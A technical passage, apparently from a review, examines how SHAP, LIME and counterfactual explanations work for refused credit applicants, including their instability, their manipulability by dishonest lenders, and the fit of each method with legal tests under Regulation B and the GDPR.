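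$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all inputs, and *S* ranges over every group of inputs without *i*. The term *v(S)* is the score when the inputs in *S* have the refused applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The bracket is the change in score when *i* switches from its reference value to the applicant's value, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* switch before *i*.

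Lundberg and Lee prove that, once *v* is fixed, this is the only additive division with the following three properties. The contributions add up exactly to the gap they explain. An input missing from the case gets zero. If the model changes so that an input's effect grows or stays the same, whatever the other inputs are, its contribution does not fall. LIME with its usual settings does not guarantee the first or third property, as the 22.5 points above illustrate.

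Suppose the reference applicant earns 40,000 euros, has debt of 30% and has spent six years in her job. She scores 80, which is 60 more than the refused applicant. The difference in income lowers the score by 20 points in any order. The difference in debt lowers it by 10 points if debt switches before time in the job, and by 20 if it switches afterwards, because it then triggers the penalty. Each happens in half of the orders, so debt gets the average, −15. By the same reasoning, time in the job gets −25. The table adds a reference applicant who earns more.

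| Input | Refused applicant | Reference A | Contribution against A | Reference B | Contribution against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousand euros) | 30 | 40 | −20 | 60 | −60 |
| Debt (% of income) | 40 | 30 | −15 | 20 | −25 |
| Years in job | 2 | 6 | −25 | 3 | −10 |
| Score or total | 20 | 80 | −60 | 115 | −95 |

In the comparison with A, the main reason for the refusal is her short time in the job. In the comparison with B, the main reason is her income, and her time in the job ranks last. The model and her file are the same in both comparisons, and both columns satisfy all three properties.

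SHAP may also score combinations of values that no real applicant has. When it raises the applicant's income to 40,000 euros but leaves her debt at 40% of income, it scores someone who owes 16,000 euros instead of 12,000. The alternative is to define *v(S)* as the average score of people who share the known values with the applicant. Lundberg and Lee start from this definition, then simplify it by assuming that the inputs are independent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, notes that the two versions agree only if the inputs are independent. The version based on averages has a legal drawback, because it can give a negative contribution to age, which the lender's formula doesn't contain. Young people tend to have short job histories, so learning that an applicant is 22 lowers her expected score. A US lender could hardly list age as a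 reason, since the official commentary to Regulation B confines the reasons to factors the lender actually scored.

### The reference and the principal reasons

If the lender's letter names two reasons, they would be time in the job and income under reference A, and income and debt under reference B. If the file understates her time in the job, only the letter based on A would lead her to the mistake.

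Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice explains why the lender refused instead of approving, and because applicants can learn most from a comparison with people who only just qualified. By that standard, A is better than B. But several references can be equally close to the threshold, since more income, less debt or more years in the job would each have been enough to get her the loan. If the reference applicant differs from her in only one of these ways and scores exactly 60, SHAP attributes the whole 40-point gap to that input, so the lender determines the main reason by choosing the reference.

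Commonly used references may be further from the threshold. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), which sets out a procedure from researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, describes references with maximum or near-maximum values as common. It also considers using the approved point nearest to each applicant as the reference, but warns that a reference that varies between applicants may be hard to explain to customers. *Do not explain without context* (2021) showed on credit data that one applicant's explanation changed depending on whether the reference group was all applicants, those who repaid or those who defaulted.

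Averaging over a group of real applicants avoids contrived comparisons. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares each refused applicant with observed applicants in a fixed band of passing scores. It sorts the inputs into six blocks, so 64 runs of the model per reference applicant give exact Shapley values. The paper finds that these blocks can be too coarse for a refusal letter, since a bad result for revolving credit could reflect high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit. It also acknowledges that Shapley's formula does not determine which passing applicants to use. That choice remains a matter of judgement, but a lender can choose one group for all applicants, disclose it and keep a record of it, so that it cannot vary the group to suit a particular letter.

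SHAP splits a joint effect equally among the features involved, which can also keep an important feature out of the reasons given to an applicant. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to an applicant's risk score but add nothing separately, while delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. SHAP assigns 2 each to history and utilisation, so a letter giving the two largest reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the utilisation would remove all 4. If the utilisation figure was a clerical error, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

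The running example has a milder version of this problem. If the applicant matched A's income and debt, she would score 60 and get the loan, because lower debt cancels the whole penalty. But from the contributions measured against A, she might conclude that she would gain only 35 points and still be refused at 55. Ranking inputs by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't solve this. When two conditions both hold and either is enough to trigger a penalty, changing only one has no effect, so the ranking would attribute the penalty to neither.

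US law does not specify how to resolve these questions. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) warned against reading the commentary's sample methods as a precise definition of a principal reason. Shanklin and colleagues report that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its 2022 guidance on complex models in 2025. The commentary still forbids lenders to omit any factor that was a principal reason.

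### Disagreement between methods and settings

The best-known evidence that attribution methods disagree comes from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022). The paper applied six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on four datasets. These included German Credit, a much-used set of 1,000 loan applicants, and COMPAS, which holds records of criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly reversed order for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has 20 inputs to COMPAS's seven. On images, however, LIME and SHAP ranked regions in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. In interviews, 21 of 25 data scientists said they had run into such disagreements at work.

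Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that such explanations are useful for debugging and research, where everyone wants the same thing, but not in disputes. When they used four methods to explain one model's prediction of a person's income, the explanations clearly differed. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP explained them differently even for a patient on whom they agreed. A lender and a refused applicant have opposing interests, so the lender can pick whichever plausible method, model and reference data give the explanation that suits it best, without breaking any rule of the method.

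One reply is that the methods disagree because they measure different things. LIME's coefficients describe how the score changes near the applicant, while SHAP divides the difference between her score and a reference score among the features. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to choices like these and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, and it means that someone who knows the settings can reproduce the explanation. But it does not really answer Bordt and colleagues, who accept that the methods measure different things and object that the lender decides which of them to report.

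Newer work on credit data also finds that the methods disagree, though less in some respects. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME agreed on eight of the ten most important inputs to a credit risk model overall, but not on their order. LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP rankings across models of credit card default in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest predictors kept stable ranks, while the others moved a good deal. That is mildly reassuring for letters that list only a few reasons, though the paper warns against citing an input to customers if it ranks high in one model and much lower in others.

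Data preparation can affect an explanation as much as the choice of method. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept a classifier fixed and grouped one continuous input, age, into bands. This changed the predicted class in at most 5.8% of cases, but in between 45% and 94% of cases the SHAP values changed substantially while the class stayed the same. The paper shows that banding amounts to explaining the same model for a slightly different person, so SHAP did not malfunction. Still, a customer who reads "age" in a letter will take it to mean her actual age, not the band.

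### Different answers from repeated runs

Exact SHAP values require a score for every combination of inputs. Three inputs have eight combinations, 16 have 65,536 and 40 have over a trillion. General-purpose versions therefore sample the combinations and the reference data, so a second run can give a different answer.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured the effect with five kinds of model and four datasets. They explained each test case five times, with a new draw of 100 reference cases each time. For one German Credit applicant, to whom the model gave a 94% probability of being a bad risk, two runs produced top-three lists with no inputs in common. One list contained the loan amount, existing credits and the loan's duration, and the other contained savings, current account status and credit history. This was an extreme case. For the median applicant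 in that dataset, the same three inputs appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

The problem was much worse on Give Me Some Credit, a larger lending dataset. With a neural network, the top reason changed at least once in five runs for 68% of its 9,000 test cases, compared with 8% in German Credit. Explanations could be unstable even when the model was confident in its prediction. Using more reference cases made them more stable. The top three inputs differed between 49% of pairs of runs with 100 reference cases and 19% with 1,600. Computing explanations for all 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each, so a lender that writes individual letters would have time to use a much larger sample than 100.

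Lenders can avoid this problem for tree-based models. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) introduced TreeExplainer, which uses the structure of the trees to compute Shapley values exactly in a reasonable time. Hwang and colleagues used sampling even for trees because they wanted to compare all models in the same way, so their results for trees overstate the instability that a lender using TreeExplainer would face. Exact computation removes the sampling noise, but the values still depend on the choice of reference data.

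A lender could also reuse one fixed sample of reference cases, which would make the explanations repeatable but not necessarily faithful. Hwang and colleagues tested a common shortcut that condenses the reference data into 100 typical cases. Repeated runs varied little, but for a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit data, the top three inputs differed from those calculated with the full reference data in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for plain random samples.

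LIME draws its altered copies at random, so it has the same weakness, and most recent tests find it less stable than SHAP. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* reports that LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats, and *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) gives it lower stability scores than SHAP on several business datasets, including German Credit. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) places both methods below its threshold for acceptable robustness on two financial datasets. However, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) ranks LIME as the most stable method on German Credit. These papers define stability differently, and a lender would need to test its own model with its own settings.

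### Hiding a biased model

LIME and SHAP both run the model on altered cases, many of which are implausible, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* how a dishonest company could exploit this. They built models that decided purely by race or gender, and trained a detector to tell altered cases from real ones. The combined model discriminated against real people but switched to a harmless rule whenever the detector recognised an altered case.

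The attack on LIME replaced race with the harmless input as the top reason for every COMPAS test case, and replaced gender for 91% of German Credit applicants. It worked less often against SHAP, succeeding for 84% of COMPAS cases and 85% of German Credit applicants. When the harmless rule used two inputs, the COMPAS figure fell to 67%. The German Credit model designed to fool SHAP also failed to reproduce the original biased decisions in 20% of test cases.

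Later researchers have tried to fix this weakness. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the COMPAS experiment and found combinations of LIME and SHAP that detect the hidden bias substantially better than either method alone. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) uses the same set-up to argue that its new method resists such attacks. But the models in that test were designed to deceive SHAP and LIME, so the test cannot show how the new method would fare against an attack aimed at it.

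The attack requires deliberate fraud, and an examiner who can read the code has a reasonable chance of finding the detector. An examiner who suspects discrimination can also ignore the explanations and simply compare the model's decisions for men and women. Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations are redundant for anyone who can query the model. That seems too strong, because direct tests only address suspicions the examiner already has, and nobody would have thought of testing a religion classifier for the word "Posting". A lender also hardly needs a detector to hide an awkward reason while appearing honest, since it can choose a reference group that pushes that reason down the list.

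### Attribution against the five legal tests

The assessment of feature attribution is different for a notice to a refused applicant than for a technical file for staff and authorities. In the table, we assume a careful lender that computes SHAP values exactly against a fixed reference group.

| Legal test | Notice to an individual | Technical file |
|---|---|---|
| True to the model | Yes, relative to the reference | Yes, if it records the reference and settings |
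| Specific to the case | Yes | Yes for single cases, no for averages |
| Understandable | The list of reasons is, the numbers hardly | Yes, to specialists |
| Usable for a challenge | Partly | As a source of leads |
| Checkable by others | Not by the applicant | Yes, with access to the model and reference data |

Notices based on attribution are weakest at helping applicants challenge a decision. A list of reasons can lead an applicant to a wrong entry in her file only if that entry is on the list, and reference B shows how easily it can be left out. A contribution of −15 for debt does not tell her how much debt would have been acceptable. She also cannot apply her explanation to other applicants, for the reasons that Günther and colleagues prove. Attribution is a defensible way to choose principal reasons under Regulation B, provided the lender sets the reference near the approval threshold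 and checks separately for joint effects. For the GDPR, it can supply part of an answer by showing which data counted and roughly how much, but a controller would still have to explain the procedure that turned those data into a result.

Attribution suits a technical file better than a letter because the file has room for details the letter must leave out. A provider can record the reference data, the software settings and the variation across repeated runs, as Hwang and colleagues recommend, and report results for several reference groups side by side. An auditor can then recompute a sample of explanations and compare them with the letters that applicants received. The auditor should test the decisions themselves for evidence that the model doesn't discriminate.

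## Counterfactual explanations: how they are found and how they fare in tests

A counterfactual explanation can tell a refused applicant how much debt the lender would have accepted, which a list of contributions cannot. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations as an answer to the GDPR. They expected companies to object less to explanations that did not reveal how their models work. They wanted people to receive counterfactuals after every automated decision, favourable or not, to help them understand the decision, contest it, and learn what to change next time.

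### The search for the smallest change

A lender could alter the applicant's file at random until the model approved it, but the result might ask her to change everything at once. Wachter and colleagues look instead for the approved file closest to her own. They search for the altered file *x′* that solves

$$\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

where *f* is the model, *x* the real file, *y′* the output she needs and *d* the distance between the two files. The first term grows if the altered file misses the output she needs, and the second grows with the size of the changes. The program raises *λ*, the weight on the first term, until the altered file comes close enough to the target. The search resembles training, except that training adjusts the model to fit the files, while the search holds the model fixed and adjusts the file. It can also get stuck at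 a file that is merely better than its neighbours, so Wachter and colleagues repeat it from several random starting points and keep the best result.

The distance has to make euros comparable with years. They suggest

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how widely people differ on input *k*. It is the median of their distances from the median value. A raise of 10,000 euros therefore counts as a small change where incomes vary widely and as a large one where they don't. Adding up absolute differences also tends to concentrate the change in a few inputs. This property, called sparsity, keeps the explanation short.

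Wachter and colleagues used a small neural network to show how much the distance measure matters. The network predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, admission test score and race. They searched for input values that would have given each student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and a test score of 18.3. With a plain squared distance, the search raised the grade average to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4, and the test score to 20.6. With the formula above, it left the grade average unchanged and raised the test score to 34.9.

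The same thing happens with realistic values. The applicant in the running example would have passed with an income of 50,000 euros, debt of 10% of income, or eight years in her job. Suppose the lender could measure the MADs in any of three groups of customers.

| Group | MAD of income, debt and years | Distance to income of 50,000 | Distance to debt of 10% | Distance to eight years | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
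| A | 10, 10, 5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 | Eight years |
| B | 20, 10, 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | Higher income |
| C | 10, 25, 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.0 | Lower debt |

Every row uses the same formula, model and applicant. The lender's choice of which group to measure determines which of the three changes she hears about, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one group. A short distance also doesn't mean that a change is easy to make, since nobody can speed up gaining six more years in a job. Wachter and colleagues recognise that the closest counterfactual may not be the most useful one, and often prefer to give several.

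### How many counterfactuals one case has

Even the lender's short formula allows many counterfactual explanations. Suppose income can rise only in steps of 5,000 euros, debt can fall only in steps of 5 percentage points, and time in the job counts in whole years. Then 18 combinations of changes would get the applicant the loan but would fail if any one step were undone. Three of them change a single input. Another raises her income to 40,000 euros, lowers her debt to 35% and adds one year in the job.

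Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, built a program called DiCE that returns several counterfactuals at once. For a set of *k* counterfactuals *c*, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\mathrm{loss}\bigl(f(c_i),y'\bigr)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i}d(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\det K,\qquad K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+d(c_i,c_j)}$$

The first term penalises counterfactuals that the model would still refuse, and the second penalises those far from the real file. The third rewards sets whose members differ. With two counterfactuals, the determinant is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and about 0.94 at a distance of 3, so the reward for variety soon levels off.

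DiCE also lets users, such as lenders, set a permitted range for each input or keep inputs like age fixed. Some results may still be implausible because the search changes each input as if it were independent of the rest. It could propose, for example, that someone gain a higher degree and become younger. Mothilal and colleagues filter out such cases with rules about cause and effect.

The search can fail to find an altered file that the model approves. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports that all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid on two credit datasets, German Credit and LendingClub. On hospital triage data, the valid share ranged from 68% to 99% across five configurations. A lender can catch these failures by running every counterfactual through the model before sending it, although some applicants might then get fewer suggestions or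 none.

A diverse set of counterfactuals makes it more likely that the applicant finds a change she can make. The lender still chooses which ones she sees, because it sets the two weights, the permitted ranges and the number of counterfactuals it sends.

### When the model changes before the applicant returns

Of the 18 combinations above, 16 give a score of exactly 60, including all three single changes. If the lender raises its threshold to 65 while the applicant is following the advice, all 16 fail. The other two combine an income of 45,000 euros with either debt of 35% or a third year in the job. They score 65 and still pass. To pass with a single change, she would now need an income of 52,500 euros, debt of 5% or nine years in the job.

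Retraining has a similar effect because it moves the boundary between approval and refusal slightly, and the closest counterfactual lies almost on that boundary. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) trained neural networks on four datasets, generated counterfactuals for people with unfavourable predictions, and tested each counterfactual on 200 changed versions of the network. There were eight kinds of change, including retraining on resampled data, starting from different random weights, and adding small random changes to the existing weights. The table gives results for HELOC, a dataset on home equity credit lines. Distance is the average change per input, in MADs.

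| Method | Still valid after the model changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The search of Wachter and colleagues | 52% | 0.44 |
| APΔS | 95% | 0.36 |
| BetaRCE | 98% | 0.92 |
| RobX, balanced setting | 100% | 0.96 |
| RobX, strict setting | 100% | 1.37 |

About half of the ordinary counterfactuals failed, although even the most disruptive change, retraining on resampled data, altered only 4.9% of the networks' predictions on average across the four datasets. A lender that checked only whether its new model agreed with the old one would see little difference.

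The more robust methods test each candidate before returning it. BetaRCE tests it on 32 retrained models. RobX checks whether the model also approves slightly different files nearby, and if not, moves the candidate towards a real approved case. Both methods' counterfactuals require changes about twice as large as those found by the ordinary search. APΔS tests candidates on copies of the network with slightly altered weights. Its counterfactuals on HELOC were closer than the ordinary ones and far more durable, but on breast cancer data only 11% stayed valid when the network was retrained from new random weights. On HELOC, the method had allowed for weight changes about six times as large, which probably explains part of the difference.

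A lender should test counterfactuals against the kind of update it makes. The benchmark is no substitute, because Kostrzewa and Zięba used only neural networks and numerical inputs, and did not consider which inputs people can change or how long the changes take.

Other recent methods build in robustness. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) looks for altered files that many plausible versions of the model would approve with high confidence and little disagreement, and proves that they stay valid up to a given amount of model change. In one example, a counterfactual was generated for a model trained on 70% of the data, and its probability stayed well above the required level after the model changed. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) trains a generator once and then lets the user set the average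 approval probability that a group of models must reach. It reports better robustness than earlier methods and competitive results on other measures. A lender could use that setting to offer an easier but riskier suggestion alongside a safer one.

In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) change how the model is trained rather than how counterfactuals are searched for. They use counterfactuals during training so that those later found for the model are plausible and actionable, and report that this also makes the model harder to fool with deliberately altered inputs. A lender would have to retrain a model already in use to apply this method.

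### Changing the score without changing the risk

Suppose the applicant transfers a loan of 9,000 euros to her brother's name but keeps paying it herself. Her recorded debt falls from 12,000 to 3,000 euros, which is 10% of her income, and the lender approves her. The counterfactual about debt was correct about the model, but acting on it did not change how likely she is to repay, which is what the lender wanted to predict.

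*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) defines three kinds of method that treat this problem differently. Each minimises the person's effort, subject to a different condition.

| Method | Condition |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | The model approves the altered file |
| Causal recourse | After the person acts, and the action's effects on other inputs have followed, the model probably approves |
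| Improvement-focused recourse | After the person acts, she probably has the quality the model tries to predict |

Causal recourse would take into account that a higher income lowers the applicant's debt ratio, so it would recommend an income of 40,000 euros instead of 50,000. It could still recommend the transfer to her brother. Only the third method rules this out, because it requires a real improvement in her ability to repay.

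König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, introduced the third method and compared it with the others in three simulations, where they knew each person's true state. In the first, an employer predicts programming skill from education, experience and activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. In the second, a hospital predicts whether visitors are free of Covid. The third is abstract, and every input is a cause of the outcome. The last column below shows how often other models trained on the same data accepted people who had followed the advice.

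| Simulation | Method | Accepted | Really improved | Accepted by other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming skill | Counterfactual | 100% | 0% | 76% |
| | Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Covid | Counterfactual | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| | Improvement-focused | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All inputs are causes | Counterfactual | 100% | 41% | 60% |
| | Improvement-focused | 100% | 95% | 99% |

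In the first simulation, the counterfactuals recommended more GitHub activity, while the improvement-focused method recommended a degree or work experience. The zeros are partly a result of the set-up, because the researchers made it almost effortless to increase GitHub activity and much harder to get more education. Real lenders may use inputs that offer fewer shortcuts. In the Covid results, advice that brought no real improvement also produced favourable predictions just as reliably from other models trained on the same data.

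That durability may disappear once many people follow the advice. If thousands of applicants transfer their debts to relatives, recorded debt will predict repayment less well, and a retrained model will give it less weight. König, Fokkema and colleagues tested this with a model that predicted first-year grades from data on college students. They simulated rejected applicants following the advice they were given, then retrained the model on a mixture of old and new data. The acceptance rate of people who had followed counterfactual or causal recourse advice fell by nearly 80%, but the rate for improvement-focused advice did not change. As in the earlier simulations, they had set the effort each action required so that the shortcut was attractive.

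König and colleagues also prove that advice to change real causes can fail. Suppose an employer rejects only people who have no degree and show no GitHub activity, and these people tend to lack an unrecorded quality such as the ability to work independently. If many of them get degrees, the average graduate becomes less independent, and a retrained model may stop accepting graduates. The paper identifies conditions that rule this out, but an employer could check them only if it knew a good deal about how its data arise.

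Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, adjust the model and the advice together. They repeatedly retrain a linear scoring model on data that include people's expected responses, until retraining no longer changes it. The resulting model had a lower prediction error after people responded than one trained without regard to their responses, both on partly simulated loan data and on records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. The advantage grew as responses became stronger. On the loan data, however, full retraining did not reach a stable model when responses were strong. Another drawback is that the recommended action in their solution depends on the model, the costs and the causal links, but not on the applicant's own file, so every applicant's letter would give the same advice.

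Both approaches to improvement require a causal model of the inputs, which lenders rarely have. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models because accurate ones are hard to build and explain. They also pointed out that people can use counterfactuals to look for mistakes in their data, and that it is reasonable to treat such mistakes as independent. For example, mistyping an applicant's income does not change her debt.

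### Hiding unequal treatment

An auditor might compare how much men and women would have to change to get a loan. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, showed how a dishonest lender could pass this check. Many methods search step by step from the person's file, so they can stop at a distant counterfactual and miss a closer one. The researchers trained models so that the search stopped far away when it started from anyone's real file, but found a much closer counterfactual after a small secret adjustment to the file, such as changing the age by half a year. The lender could then apply the adjustment only for the group it favoured.

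On German Credit, DiCE's counterfactuals were at an average distance of 6.3 for women and 6.8 for men, which would look fair to an auditor. With the secret adjustment, the distance for men fell to 3.4. The effect was greatest on data about crime in US communities, where the adjustment made the favoured group's counterfactuals 20 times closer under Wachter and colleagues' method. The manipulated models were about as accurate as ordinary ones.

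Slack and colleagues also tried some defences. Starting the search from a randomly altered file reduced the advantage on the crime data to a factor of 1.2, but the model's accuracy was 75% instead of 81%. Smaller models and searches over fewer inputs also helped. The attack works only because the search overlooks closer counterfactuals, so a search guaranteed to find the closest one would defeat it. For a formula as short as the one in the running example, a program can find the closest one by trying every combination.

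The same weakness affects honest lenders, though less severely. They can easily run the altered file through the model to confirm that a counterfactual works, but they cannot easily confirm that it is the smallest change. A letter that describes it as the smallest may therefore be wrong.

### What counterfactuals reveal

Each counterfactual shows an outsider roughly where the boundary between approval and refusal lies. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020) describes an attack that uses counterfactuals from DiCE to build a copy of the model being explained.

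The running example shows how such an attack could begin. The applicant's three single changes are equivalent, so a competitor who saw them might infer that six years in a job are worth 20,000 euros of income, or about 3,300 euros a year. That estimate is too high because staying longer also removes the 10-point penalty, and the true rate is 2,500 euros a year. Seeing letters to applicants who don't incur the penalty would correct the mistake. A competitor would therefore learn little from one letter, but could learn most of a simple formula from a service that answers unlimited questions.

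Counterfactuals can also reveal other customers' data. Some methods return the nearest approved case in the training data, so the applicant would receive a real person's income, debt and employment history, without the name. Wachter and colleagues argued that counterfactuals protect privacy because a company need not disclose anyone else's data, which holds for altered files that a program generates but not for these methods. RobX only partly reduces the risk, since it moves its candidates towards real approved cases.

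### Counterfactuals against the five legal tests

A counterfactual fits the Court of Justice's remark in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* about the effect of different data. So would a statement that each extra year in the job adds 5 points, which also covers changes too small to reverse the refusal. The judgment also requires an explanation of the procedure behind the decision, which a counterfactual alone hardly provides. Wachter and colleagues themselves wrote that counterfactuals "do not attempt to convey the logic involved". A lender that sends only a counterfactual therefore takes a legal risk, which it could reduce by adding which data it used and how each item affected the score.

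How well counterfactuals meet the five tests depends on whether the applicant wants to reapply or to dispute the refusal.

| Legal test | Advice for a new application | Grounds for disputing the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| True to the model | Yes, until the model or threshold changes | Yes, for the change it names |
| Specific to the case | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Yes, though people may read too much into it | Yes, with the same caution |
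| Usable for a challenge | No, because it takes the refusal as valid | Only if it points to the disputed fact or rule |
| Checkable by others | Yes with access to the model, but real improvement is harder to check | Yes with access to the model as it was, but not that it is the smallest change |

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup argue that counterfactuals given as advice should leave out what people cannot change, whereas those used to dispute a decision must reflect what the model actually based the decision on. They describe someone refused entry to an event because a model associates her country of origin with Covid. Advice to get vaccinated might get her in next time, but only a counterfactual about her country of origin would reveal the questionable reason for the refusal.

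In the law school experiment, the counterfactuals for both Black students in the sample changed their race as well as their test score, which also showed that the model's predictions for them depended on race. A lender that holds race, sex and age constant to keep its advice realistic would never produce such a result. Wachter and colleagues also warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race played no part.

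Ordinary mistakes can go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose an applicant's file wrongly shows two years in her job instead of eight. A lender that suggests only changes people can make within a year would drop "eight years in the job", the only counterfactual that could lead her to the error, and tell her to earn more. A lender could avoid this by sending two lists, one of realistic steps for a new application and one of recorded facts that, if different, would have reversed the decision. The second list is short with three inputs, but with 20 the lender would have to select again, and the applicant would have to trust its selection.

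## Proofs and arguments about what an explanation of one decision can show

If a test on the German Credit dataset finds an explanation method unstable, another method or better settings might still have done well. A proof can rule out that possibility for a whole class of models. Most of the proofs below assume that the lender is honest and computes its explanations exactly, without sampling noise. They concern how much a refused applicant can conclude about other cases, such as her own application in two years' time or that of a colleague who got the loan.

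### When an explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues, who revised their framework in November 2026, start from what the applicant already knows, for example that the lender uses a decision tree. Her score of 20 rules out every tree that would have scored her differently. The explanation then rules out trees that would have produced a different explanation for her. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if it further narrows the scores that the model could give to other people.

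Let *F*<sub>predict</sub> be the models that fit her score, and *F*<sub>explain</sub> those that fit both her score and her explanation. Draw a random sample *S* of *n* other applicants. The explanation is informative for that *n* if

$$\Pr_{S}\bigl(F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq F_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0$$

where the bar means that only the scores of the people in *S* count. In words, there is some chance of drawing a group for whom a set of scores was possible before the explanation and impossible after it.

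A letter that merely repeats her score is perfectly faithful but fails this test. A letter that reports how steeply a tree's output rises at her file also fails. Trees are flat between their splits, so the slope is almost always zero. A zero slope rules out trees that split at exactly 30,000 euros, but a tree that splits one cent higher could treat everyone else in the sample the same way as one of those trees.

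What she learns depends on what she already knew. Suppose she believes that the lender's formula is linear, and learns that each extra 1,000 euros of income adds 2 points, each percentage point of debt subtracts 1, and each year in the job adds 5. If the formula were linear, she could work out all of it from these figures and her own score. But the 10-point penalty makes it nonlinear, so she would calculate 35 points for someone with her income and debt and five years in the job, who actually scores 45.

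### Why an exact slope can be worthless

The three rates in that example form a gradient, which lists how steeply the score rises or falls with each input for one file. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative for linear models but completely uninformative for models that are linear apart from tiny ripples. The argument starts with any rippled model that gives the applicant 20 points, and any finite group of other applicants.

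1. Nobody in the group has exactly her file, so there is a small gap around it that contains only her.
2. Inside the gap, bend the model until its slopes at her file match those in her letter. Keep her score at 20 and the ripples within the permitted size.
3. Leave the model alone outside the gap, so that everyone in the group keeps the same score.

The bent model fits both her score and her letter. The same argument works for any starting model, so her letter is consistent with any set of scores for the group.

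The ripples can be too small to matter. Suppose the lender subtracts 0.01 × sin(1000 × (income − 30)) from its formula, with income in thousands of euros. No score changes by more than 0.01 points, and hers does not change at all. But the slope of her score with respect to income drops from +2 to −8, so a lender that reported this slope would tell her, truthfully, that earning slightly more would lower her score.

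Limiting how abruptly the model's slope can change helps, because the slope at her file then has to persist for some distance. Limiting how steep the model may be doesn't solve the problem. Günther and colleagues treat LIME as a variant of the gradient, although LIME with a wide neighbourhood would average out a ripple as fine as this one.

### The results for SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

The other methods follow the same pattern, with two exceptions.

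| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, computed exactly | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees up to a known depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees up to a known depth |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | – | Even trees of unlimited depth |
| Weak counterfactual | Trees of unlimited depth, all continuous functions | Trees up to a known depth, and Lipschitz functions if the lender reports the counterfactual's score |
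| Strong counterfactual | – | Even trees of unlimited depth and all continuous functions |

The applicant's SHAP values depend on the average score and on files that share at least one exact value with hers. If inputs vary continuously, nobody in a random group shares a value with her. A tree of unlimited depth can put each of these people in a separate tiny branch and give them any score without changing her SHAP values. A tree of depth *K* has at most 2<sup>*K*</sup> end points, so a large enough group occupies all of them, and the SHAP values can no longer be adjusted separately. The negative result holds even for models that add up one function per input. SHAP recovers each function's contribution exactly for these models, but the applicant learns nothing about other people if the functions can be arbitrarily jagged.

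If an anchor has perfect precision, the applicant knows that everyone who meets its conditions gets the same decision. An anchor with 95% precision doesn't guarantee this for any finite group, because the whole group could fall among the 5% of exceptions.

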